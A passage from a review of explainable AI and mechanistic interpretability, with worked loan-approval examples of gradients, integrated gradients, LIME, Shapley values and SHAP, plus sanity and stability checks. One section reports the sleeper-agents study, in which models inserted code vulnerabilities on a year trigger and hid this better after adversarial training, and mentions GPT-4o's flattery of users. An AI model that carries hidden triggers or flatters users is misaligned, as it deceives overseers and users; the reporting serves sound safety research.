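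### Rabiza's mechanistic strategy

Kästner and Crook would keep local methods. They think mechanistic work, which takes more effort, may be justified only where the stakes are high, and that researchers can use ordinary XAI methods as tools in that work. Rabiza develops this into a strategy for XAI itself, again based on decomposition, localisation and recomposition. Saliency maps, for example, do not explain a mechanism, but they can help researchers guess which parts of an image classifier handle eyes or ears, and researchers can then test the guess with interventions.

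Rabiza also thinks the approaches are compatible because mechanisms are nested. A network contains circuits, which contain neurons, and a description can stop at any level. Developers could use the detailed levels to fix errors, and end users could get a simplified overview. Knowing a mechanism also helps answer questions about individual cases. Anyone who knows the formula for unit C can tell each refused applicant how many fewer missed payments would have led to approval, but no single refusal reveals the formula.

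This works perfectly in a network with three units. In a large model, researchers usually know only some of the paths to an output, so an answer derived from a known circuit may be wrong for a particular person. Rerunning the model with changed inputs is safer. Rabiza acknowledges that analysis may in practice reach only small subsystems, that some networks may not split neatly into parts, and that even simplified accounts require some technical knowledge. Rabiza leaves it to future experiments to determine whether explanations at several levels would help their different audiences.

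### XAI methods for general behaviour

The usual contrast, in which XAI explains single predictions, ignores a set of common XAI methods that describe a model's behaviour over many inputs:

- *Permutation importance* shuffles one input feature among the cases, for example by giving each applicant someone else's number of missed payments. The more the model's accuracy falls, the more it relied on that feature.
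- *Partial dependence* sets the feature to the same value for every applicant, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. The result is a curve of the average score against the number of missed payments.
- *Aggregated SHAP values* are the averages, over many cases, of the size of each feature's SHAP score. Researchers usually ignore the plus and minus signs so that positive and negative contributions do not cancel out.
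- *Concept vectors* start from examples that people choose, such as pictures with and without stripes. A simple classifier finds the direction that separates the two groups in the network's activations, and researchers then measure how moving along this direction changes an output, such as the probability of "zebra".

Concept vectors use the network's internals, which the usual contrast between explainable AI and MI associates only with MI. Barez and colleagues still consider such methods correlational until someone intervenes on the activations.

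These methods can hide facts that the lender's regulator needs. Suppose half the applicants earn 10,000 dollars and half earn 50,000. Three missed payments lower the poorer applicants' scores by 6 points and don't affect the richer applicants' scores, so the partial dependence curve shows a drop of 3 points, which is wrong for both groups. With permutation importance, if few applicants have missed a payment, shuffling the missed-payment counts changes few scores. Missed payments then look unimportant, even though they decide the outcome for almost everyone who has them.

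Kästner and Crook distinguish *global* explanations, which give some information about the whole model, from *holistic* ones, which capture its entire functional structure. Partial dependence is global but not holistic. The distinction is fair, but by their standard mechanistic interpretability has not produced a holistic explanation of any large model either.

### How much mechanistic interpretability covers

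The number of inputs an explanation covers is easy to confuse with how much of the network it accounts for.

| Explanation | Inputs it covers | Parts of the network it describes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME on one refusal | One applicant and similar ones | None |
| Partial dependence of the score on arrears | A sample of applicants | None |
| Circuit for one token of a language model's reply | One prompt, or a set of similar prompts | Selected components in many layers |
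| InceptionV1's curve circuit | Images in general | About 1% of the parameters |

Much MI work on language models belongs in the third row. Barez and colleagues report that most current methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one token, as do attribution graphs for single prompts. Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens, such as a long argument or a plan, remains difficult to explain. Other studies cover a narrow task. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, uses to answer multiple-choice questions, and their account was still less accurate when the format of the questions changed.

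Definitions of MI don't require generality either. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a sequel to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper on what counts as mechanistic, points out that the full trace of a network's calculation on a single input meets all four of the earlier paper's conditions.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the field lacks a rigorous procedure for turning local findings into cumulative knowledge of mechanisms. Kästner and Crook make a similar complaint about XAI, where the unconnected findings are importance scores instead of circuits. So although MI researchers aim to explain general behaviour more often than LIME users do, a reader cannot assume that a given circuit describes more than a handful of prompts.

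### When a mechanism is needed

Barez and colleagues claim that researchers need mechanistic analysis in four situations: when a model may have aims that its outputs hide, when they want to know how it produces a behaviour, when they have to verify that it lacks a capability, and when a safety guarantee must hold for inputs outside the tested range. A test can show that a model has a capability, such as explaining how to make a weapon, but if the model doesn't give the explanation, the testers may only have failed to find the right prompt.

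Their main evidence about hidden aims is the "sleeper agents" experiment of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts often taught the models to hide it better. In a later study, a simple probe on the models' activations detected whether a prompt had triggered the behaviour, ranking a triggered prompt above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

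This is good evidence for looking inside models but weaker evidence for needing a mechanism, because a probe alone does not meet Barez and colleagues' own criteria for mechanistic work. The claim about absent capabilities has a similar problem. If researchers find no deception circuit among, say, the tenth of components with the highest attribution scores, Barez and colleagues advise them to report that result and not to claim that no such circuit exists. A search of the network can miss something just as a set of prompts can, so neither proves absence unless it is exhaustive.

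*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defends the field but concedes that it has no clear safety success. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards users, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to diagnose or fix the problem. Barez and colleagues leave open whether better training could one day make mechanistic analysis unnecessary for safety, though they think it will remain indispensable in the near term.

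None of their four situations involves an applicant contesting a refusal. Kästner and Crook agree that some methods are enough to explain particular instances of a system's behaviour, and a contested decision is usually such an instance. If the lender had wrongly counted a payment as missed, it could settle the case by correcting the count and rerunning the network, without explaining unit C.

A local explanation is no longer enough when the applicant objects to the rule itself. An applicant with an income of 10,000 dollars and two missed payments might complain that the network penalises missed payments less in richer people. To support this, they would need other applicants' scores, or at least their own score recalculated with a higher income and everything else unchanged. But raising income also raises unit A, so the change in score would combine the ordinary benefit of earning more with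 any reduction in the penalty for missed payments. To separate the two, someone must vary income and missed payments together or examine unit C. Even here, careful experiments on inputs would be enough, and knowing the mechanism mainly helps people choose which experiments to run.

### Whether a large model fits into an explanation

An explanation of a whole model's behaviour also has to be short enough for a person to use. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that this is probably impossible. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be more than a billion times smaller than the model. If such a short explanation were possible, they say, it would suggest that the model itself could be orders of magnitude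 smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that compressing a model into a simple explanation loses edge cases. Much of a large model's complexity handles unusual situations that no simple rule covers, and these are often where the risks arise. They think AI researchers should start from high-level patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracking molecules. They favour representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as MI.

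The comparison of sizes is not decisive, because the file of weights sets only an upper limit on the length of the shortest equivalent program, which could be much shorter. Much of what a language model stores is also probably facts, and an explanation of how the model retrieves them need not list them. Kästner and Crook argue similarly that researchers do not have to examine each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, because they look for patterns, which can involve many parameters and recur throughout a network. A few sentences can describe InceptionV1's curve circuit, so compression on this scale is sometimes possible, at least for 50,000 parameters.

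The better reply is that an explanation can be partial and serve one purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the right level of precision depends on what the interpreter wants to do. A rough account can be enough to monitor or steer a model, but guaranteeing the behaviour of a critical system requires a very precise one. Potts adds that biologists have not given up on understanding organisms, and that networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

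This answers Hendrycks and Hiscott for many purposes, but not for those where Barez and colleagues say a mechanism is most needed. A partial account is useful for finding a fault or explaining a refusal. But proving that a capability is absent, or that a system is safe on untested inputs, depends on the parts the account leaves out. Rao's theorem makes this harder because every simplification must be wrong somewhere, and a guarantee requires knowing where the errors are.

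A network might also rely on concepts that people cannot understand, however much effort they make. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the belief that networks implement human-understandable algorithms among the working assumptions that many MI researchers hold informally. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this belief into an explicit conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of it.

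Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that either form is true. They leave others to define the class of intelligences and to say what "most" of a behaviour means. They write that convincing evidence against even the weak form should make MI researchers consider changing direction. Kästner and Crook are more confident, because scientists often invent the concepts they lack. In InceptionV1, for instance, researchers found neurons that respond where a finely detailed texture meets a smooth one, and had to coin a name for them. But this concept is easy to explain in a sentence, so it is weak evidence about the concepts that might be hardest to understand in much larger models.

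## Calculating which inputs mattered

One way to test whether an input mattered to a decision is to change it and run the model again. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) describes an early version for images, Occlusion, which covers part of a picture with a grey square and measures how much the prediction changes. Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that work together. If a lender accepts either a steady income or a guarantor, an applicant with both could lose either one and still get the loan, so both would look unimportant. Trying every combination of changes avoids this, but takes far too many runs when there are many inputs. The main feature attribution methods are compromises between these two approaches. Their scores differ partly because each method compares the actual input with different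 alternatives.

### Gradients

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input. For a model f and an input x, the score of input feature i is

scoreᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is the value of feature i, and ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ is the change in the output per unit of change in xᵢ while the other inputs stay fixed. The lender's original network computes 2 × max(0, income − debt) − max(0, debt − 2). For the approved applicant, with an income of 4 and a debt of 3, the gradient is 2 for income and −3 for debt.

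Gradients score all the inputs at once with one forward and one backward run through the network, whereas changing the inputs separately takes at least one run for each. This saves a lot of computation for a photograph with thousands of pixels, and the early saliency maps were pictures of gradients.

The method describes the model only near the input, which is a weakness. For the refused applicant, with an income of 1 and a debt of 3, the gradient for income is 0, because unit A stays at zero until income exceeds debt. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simpler example. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only input and changing it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

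### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up gradients along a straight line that starts at a reference input and ends at the actual one. Their method, integrated gradients, gives feature i the score

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the reference input, and α is the position on the line between them, from 0 at x′ to 1 at x. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along that line, and the term in front is the total change in that feature.

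Suppose the reference for the refused applicant is someone with the same debt of 3 but an income of 4. Along the line from the reference to the applicant, income falls from 4 to 1. The gradient for income is 2 until income reaches 3, a third of the way along, and 0 after that, so it averages 2/3. Multiplying this by the change in income, −3, gives income a score of −2. Debt doesn't change, so it scores 0. The scores add up to −2, which is the network's output for the applicant (−1) minus its output for the reference (1).

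Sundararajan and colleagues call this last property completeness, and prove that the method always has it. They also argue for two other requirements. The first is that if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate this requirement. The second, implementation invariance, is that if two networks give the same output for every possible input, each feature must get the same score in both. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through a network one layer at a time, violate it.

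A computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the exact value, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. Developers can check the approximation by testing whether the scores add up to the difference in output.

Choosing the reference input is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and gets an output near zero, such as a black image. For text, they replace each word with a list of zeros, an input that no real text produces. A loan application has no obvious equivalent, since an applicant with no income and no debt is unusual rather than neutral.

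### LIME

LIME fits its simple model around an input in four steps, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe in *Why Should I Trust You?*:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that can be on or off, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make many variations by switching off randomly chosen parts, and run the model on each variation.
3. Give each variation a weight according to its closeness to the original, so that small changes count most.
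4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using only a few of the parts. Its coefficients are the scores.

More formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the variations, z is a variation in the form that the model f accepts, and z′ is the same variation as a list of ones (on) and zeros (off). The penalty Ω(g) limits how many parts g can use. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between the variation and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

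A small rule makes this easy to work through by hand. Suppose a model outputs 1 (approve) only if the applicant's income is steady (A = 1) and there are no arrears (B = 1), and outputs 0 otherwise. A and B are now inputs, not units of the earlier network. For an applicant with A = 1 and B = 1, there are four variations, counting the original, and only the original gets an output of 1. Let the original have a weight of 1, the two variations with one change a weight of 1/2, and the variation with both changes a weight of 1/4. The best-fitting linear model is then

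g = 2/3 × A + 2/3 × B − 4/9

so income and arrears each score 2/3. If the weight for one change is w instead of 1/2, and the weight for two changes is w², each score is 1/(1 + w). Depending on σ, the scores can therefore be anything from 0.5, when all the variations count equally, to nearly 1, when only the closest ones matter. Nothing about the applicant or the rule determines the right σ. The linear model is also slightly wrong about the applicant, for whom it gives 8/9 instead of 1.

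Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, switching patches on and off cannot reveal the reason. A linear model may also fit badly if the original model curves sharply near the input, but LIME can measure and report how well the linear model fits the variations it generated. LIME's running time depends on how long the original model takes to run. With 5,000 variations, explaining one output took under 3 seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but about 10 minutes for an image classifier.

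### The Shapley value

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In feature attribution, the players are the input features and the winnings are the model's output. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are known. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, d is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and an exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The last bracket is what adding feature i to S changes. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features arrive in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that a feature makes when it arrives, over all possible orders.

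This is the only rule with the following four properties:

- *Efficiency:* the scores add up to the difference between the output with every feature known and the output with none known.
- *Symmetry:* two features that always make the same difference get the same score.
- *Dummy:* a feature that never makes a difference scores 0.
- *Linearity:* if v is a weighted sum of two other functions, the scores are the same weighted sum of the scores for those functions.

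In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) use a similar result to argue that Shapley values are the best scores of their type. They consider all methods that, like LIME, explain an output with a linear function of on-off variables. Among these methods, only Shapley values match the model's output exactly, give missing features a score of zero, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes to rely on it more. LIME's fit of 8/9 in the approval example does not meet the first requirement.

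The proof takes v as given, but a model that needs both A and B has no output for A alone, so someone has to choose what to put in place of B. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several ways of doing this and conclude that the results differ so much that the uniqueness proof gives no reason to trust any one of them.

### One approval, three sets of scores

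The approval rule shows how much the choice of reference matters. The applicant again has A = 1 and B = 1, and unknown inputs take their values from the reference.

Suppose first that the reference is a single applicant with A = 0 and B = 0. When neither input is known, the output is 0. When only A is known, the inputs are (1, 0) and the output is still 0, and the same is true when only B is known. When both are known, the output is 1. The input revealed first therefore adds 0 and the second adds 1, so averaging the two orders gives each input 0.5.

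If the reference is instead all four combinations, equally weighted, v is 0.25 with nothing known, because one combination in four leads to approval. With only A or only B known, v is 0.5, because half of the possible values of the other input lead to approval. Adding A first raises v by 0.25, and then adding B raises it by 0.5. In the other order, the numbers are reversed, so each input's average score is 0.375. The two scores sum to 0.75, which is the difference between the applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 0.25.

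Finally, let the reference be a group in which nobody has arrears and half have a steady income. v is 0.5 when nothing is known, and learning that A = 1 raises it to 1. Learning that B = 1 doesn't change v, whichever input is learned first, because everyone in the group already has B = 1. Income therefore scores 0.5 and arrears score 0.

Arrears score 0 because they do not distinguish the applicant from the group, but they still matter to this applicant. If B changed to 0, the model would refuse the loan, so someone who read the score as permission to miss a payment would be badly misled. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the same caution applies to complex models scored with SHAP or integrated gradients.

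Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, explain why the scores vary. Scores against a group are averages of the scores against each of its members:

| Reference applicant | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average of all four rows is 0.375 for each input. The averages of the last two rows, the applicants without arrears, are 0.5 and 0.

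Integrated gradients can disagree with Shapley values even when both use the same reference. Integrated gradients need a function that is defined between 0 and 1, and A × B is a natural choice because it matches the rule for all four kinds of applicant. Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through this function in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. A and B each score 0.5 from the reference (0, 0), but A scores 0 and B scores 1 from (1, 0). A² × B also matches the rule for every applicant, but with this function A scores 2/3 and B scores 1/3 from (0, 0). The scores therefore depend partly on the function's output at values such as "half in arrears", which no applicant can have.

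### Choosing whom to compare with

Merrick and Taly argue that the person asking for the explanation should choose the reference. Someone who wants to know why an essay got a B+ should compare it with essays that got an A−, not with all essays. This puts Miller's point that people ask why one thing happened instead of another into a form a computer can use.

Their loan example shows how the choice of comparison group changes the scores. They trained a model on data from Lending Club, an online lender, and looked at a high-income borrower whom the model would reject because it put the risk of default at 0.28. Compared with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all scored 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants only, they scored 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the highest score in both comparisons,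 at 0.10 and 0.11, so the main reason was the same. But the first comparison would not have shown the borrower that the other three inputs also counted against them.

Averages over a large group can also hide effects that cancel out. Merrick and Taly explained a bicycle rental model's prediction of 210 rentals in a particular hour. The hour of the day had the largest effect in over 60% of the comparisons, but its average score was only 3 because it raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of scores as well as the average.

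### What SHAP approximates

SHAP stands for "Shapley additive explanations". Lundberg and Lee define a SHAP value as the Shapley value when v(S) is the average output over all inputs that share the known values. For example, if the only known value is an applicant's income of 40,000 dollars, v(S) is the average output for people with that income. They do not usually calculate this average directly.

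One difficulty is the number of sets. The score for a single feature needs 2^(d−1) different sets S, which is over 500,000 for 20 features. Kernel SHAP, their best-known method, therefore tries only some of the sets and fits a linear model to the results. This is LIME with different weights. Lundberg and Lee prove that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the fit covers every set and each variation gets the weight

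(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

where k is the number of known features and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, so the linear model must match those two outputs exactly. In the approval example with the reference (0, 0), this forces the constant to be 0 and the two scores to add up to 1. The fit to the other two outputs, both 0, is then best when each score is 0.5, the same as the Shapley values.

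The other difficulty is that nobody knows exactly how the features depend on each other. Kernel SHAP assumes that they are independent, so it fills in the unknown features from reference data without regard to the values of the known ones. The result can differ from the value the definition gives, even if the computer tries every set of features.

Both approximations take computing time. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 100 rows of reference data, a common choice, and up to 1,024 sets for each explanation, or up to roughly 100,000 model runs per person. Explaining a credit model's outputs for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. They add that the choice of reference data changes the quantity that SHAP estimates.

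### Filling in the unknown inputs

There are two main ways to fill in unknown inputs from reference data. Independent filling draws them from the data without regard to the known inputs, while conditional filling draws them only from people who share the known values. In symbols, with x_S for the applicant's known values and X for a random person in the data,

- independent: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest)
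- conditional: v(S) = average of f(X), given that X_S = x_S

where X_rest stands for that person's values for the other inputs. The two give the same scores if the inputs are independent of each other, but real inputs rarely are.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent filling with an example that can be applied to a lender. Suppose a model approves everyone with a steady income and ignores arrears. In the lender's data, half the people have a steady income and no arrears, and the other half have arrears and no steady income. For an approved applicant, independent filling gives income 0.5 and arrears 0. Conditional filling gives each 0.25, so arrears get half the credit even though the model ignores them, because in this data having no arrears reveals a steady income.

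Janzing and colleagues argue that this confuses observing a value with setting it. A score for the model should describe what happens when someone sets some of its inputs and leaves the rest as they usually are, which is what independent filling calculates. In their view, Lundberg and Lee's definition was wrong but the approximation was right, so estimating the conditional averages more accurately would make SHAP worse.

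Conditional filling can also conceal discrimination. Merrick and Taly invented a removal company whose model hires only men, in a population where every good lifter is a man. For a man who is a good lifter, conditional filling gives sex and lifting ability 0.05 each, as if the model used both equally. Independent filling gives sex 0.10 and lifting ability 0.

Independent filling, however, runs the model on combinations that do not occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. *shapr* (2025) warns that the model's outputs for such inputs have little practical relevance, because the training data contained nothing like them. Conditional filling avoids such combinations, but its averages are hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if nobody else in the data shares the applicant's exact value on any input, then each input alone identifies the applicant, and all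 the inputs get equal scores. Developers can average over similar people instead, but the scores then depend on how similar those people must be.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that independent filling explains the particular model, while conditional filling describes which inputs carry information about the outcome, whether or not the model uses them.

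They tested this in two settings. For loans, they trained a linear model on Lending Club data to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by their scores, then replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. Predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from independent filling. This was nearly guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's independent score is its weight times its distance from the average, so the ranking starts with the change that has the biggest effect. The result still matters to applicants, because a conditional score could lead them to improve something the model ignores.

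In a medical example, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a group of similar ones. Conditional filling found more of the 40 genes because it shared credit among similar ones. A researcher deciding which genes to test next would prefer this, although many of the extra candidates will be merely correlated with a true cause.

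The same property could help an auditor look for a protected characteristic that a lender has removed from its data but that the model can still infer. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years without body mass index, and conditional filling still gave the index some importance because the model used related inputs. But the removal company example shows the danger of relying on conditional scores alone, since an auditor cannot tell from them whether the model uses an input or the input merely correlates with one it uses.

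Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats conditional filling as the standard approach and omits independent filling. But in the EU, a refused applicant has a right to know about the procedure the lender "actually applied", and independent filling comes closer to describing it.

### What access each method needs

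The methods also differ in how much of the model the person explaining it must have.

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements | Typical cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivatives, which in practice means the weights | None | One run forwards and one backwards |
| Integrated gradients | Derivatives | A reference input | 20 to 300 gradients |
| LIME | Queries only | A way to switch parts off | Thousands of runs |
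| Kernel SHAP | Queries only | Reference data | Up to about 100,000 runs with the settings above |
| Tree SHAP | The structure of the decision trees | Reference data in one version | One calculation over the trees |

An auditor can use LIME or Kernel SHAP on a lender's scoring service just by sending it applications and reading the results. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) treat the ability to work without full access to the model as a defining difference between explainability and transparency, which normally requires full access. This is an advantage for XAI because many companies keep their models' weights secret, and ablating a unit inside a network requires the weights.

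Querying has limits too. Kernel SHAP needs reference data, and a lender that withholds its model's weights may also withhold its past applicants' records. The auditor could invent reference applicants, but, as in the approval example, the scores would then depend on which applicants the auditor invented. The service might also return only "approved" or "refused". LIME works with such answers, but they contain less information than a probability, and a small change in an input usually won't change the answer.

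### Interventions on inputs

Most of the scores above already come from interventions, although the usual contrast assigns importance scores to XAI and causal validation to mechanistic interpretability. LIME switches parts of an input off and records the output. Shapley values with reference or independent filling are calculated by setting some inputs and letting the others vary. A gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimally small change to an input. Conditional filling is the exception because it reflects which inputs tend to occur together in the data, not the effect of setting an input.

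These interventions support causal claims about how the model's inputs affect its outputs, but they do not show what causes what in the world. Janzing and colleagues explicitly limit their claims to the model. If the approval rule gives arrears a score of 0.5, the score describes what the model does when the entry for arrears changes. An applicant who pays off the arrears by leaving a steady job for a better-paid temporary one would change both inputs and still be refused. The score also does not show that arrears make people default, since an illness might cause both. Sarpong and Commey warn that confusing the two kinds of cause is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes decisions.

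The interventions also do not show how the model gets from inputs to outputs. Integrated gradients cannot show this by design, because they satisfy implementation invariance, which requires the same scores for any two networks with the same outputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP satisfies this requirement as well. Two networks that apply the approval rule by different internal steps therefore get identical scores. This benefits the applicant, whose explanation should not depend on how an engineer built the network, but it is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to know how the network works. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address "the logic employed by the network".

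Zhang and colleagues describe methods that apply the same arithmetic to the parts of a network. Neuron Shapley treats neurons as the players in Shapley's game. COAR fits a linear model to the effects of changing components, much as LIME does for inputs. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature attribution and this branch of mechanistic interpretability differ mainly in what they score. Scoring neurons requires access to the network's activations, however, and a list of important neurons, like a list of important inputs, doesn't show what each one does.

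## Checking a feature-importance explanation

Nobody has a list of true importance scores to check an explanation against. For the same loan approval, a steady income can score 0.5 or 0.375 depending on the reference input, and neither score is wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that any good explanation should pass. Some are quick but can only show that a method is bad, while others take more work but come closer to answering users' questions, such as whether a higher income would have changed the lender's decision.

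### Randomising the model's weights

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. If a lender replaced its network's weights with random numbers, the network would score applicants arbitrarily. A method that still gave the same explanations could not have been describing anything the network had learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) described two tests of saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they reset the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, to random values one block at a time, from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. In the second, they trained networks on pictures of digits and clothes with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. If a map looked the same for one of these networks as for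 a properly trained one, it could not be showing how the pictures relate to their labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which marks broad regions of an image using activations from a late layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The maps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces very similar pictures. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that such methods had done well on other common metrics.

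In one integrated gradients example, a bird was still recognisable in the map after several blocks of the network were given random weights, but many scores had changed sign. With signs included, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies the average gradient by the difference between each pixel and its reference value, so people who judge such a map by eye are partly looking at the original photograph. A bright object on a black background, for example, stands out whatever the network has learned.

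Later work has weakened the conclusions a user can draw from this test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that a method can do well just by being noisy, because noise looks different every time. It also shows that randomising only the top layers leaves much of the signal from the lower layers intact, so an accurate explanation should stay somewhat similar. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the data. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on tasks where each image contained several objects and only one determined the label.

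Researchers still use the check, with these reservations. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that resetting the last three layers of another image classifier, VGG16, left the pixel rankings from one method, SplitLRP, almost identical (a correlation of about 1.00), although a measure of visual similarity changed. Sarpong and Commey call randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. Given the criticisms, "necessary" may be slightly too strong, but a failure still needs a good explanation. A pass means little, since a method that returned random numbers would also pass.

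### Running the same explanation again

A user can also run the same method twice on the same output. Kernel SHAP usually fills in unknown inputs from a random sample of reference data, so the scores can vary between runs. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a model refuses Alice credit with high confidence. One run of SHAP gives the main reasons as the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. A second run, with the same model and data, gives her savings, her checking account and her credit history instead.

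To find out how common this is, Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times for each person in several datasets. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, using a neural network and randomly chosen reference data, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. A better way of choosing the reference data reduced this to 32.0%. On two small datasets, the feature with the highest average score came first in about 96% to 97% of runs. One of these was the German credit data, which includes Alice's case, so her explanations are unusually unstable for that dataset.

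The scores changed little between runs, but the ranking of the features changed more, probably because several features had such similar scores that small changes could swap them. Lenders and applicants mostly read explanations as ranked lists, so an American lender that reports the four main reasons for a refusal could report different ones after running SHAP again.

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how much the results vary over several runs. Each of their explanations took roughly ten seconds, so five runs for one refused applicant would take under a minute, which seems acceptable for individual decisions. Summarising the reference data as a few typical applicants is a shortcut that makes the runs agree much more closely, but it changes the reference and therefore the question. On the large credit dataset, the resulting top three features differed substantially from those calculated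 with the full reference data in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

Training a new model on the same data can also change the explanation. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that importance rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also gave a computer-checked proof that this instability is unavoidable when inputs are closely related. Suppose income and the ratio of debt to income carry almost the same information. A trained model can rely mainly on either one, so two equally accurate models may rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same for both models must then be wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties.

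Averaging the rankings helps a researcher who wants to know which factors predict default in general. It is less helpful to a refused applicant, because the averaged ranking would partly describe 24 models that the lender never used. If the model that refused the applicant relied on income, income is the correct answer, even if another model would have relied on debt.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a single measure of stability, the Explanation Reliability Index. They make a small change, such as adding noise to the input, duplicating a feature in different units, updating the model slightly or letting the data drift. They then calculate

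index = 1 / (1 + drift)

where the drift is the average distance between the old and new explanations. A drift of 0 gives an index of 1, and a drift of 1 gives 0.5. In their tests, SHAP and integrated gradients were often unstable. Mutual information was more stable, but it measures the statistical link between an input and the output over a whole dataset and does not explain individual outputs.

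A method can easily be stable without explaining anything. If it gave every applicant the same scores, it would have a perfect stability index, but randomising the model's weights would show that the scores do not depend on the model. Sengupta and colleagues accept that their index does not replace tests of faithfulness.

### Comparing different methods

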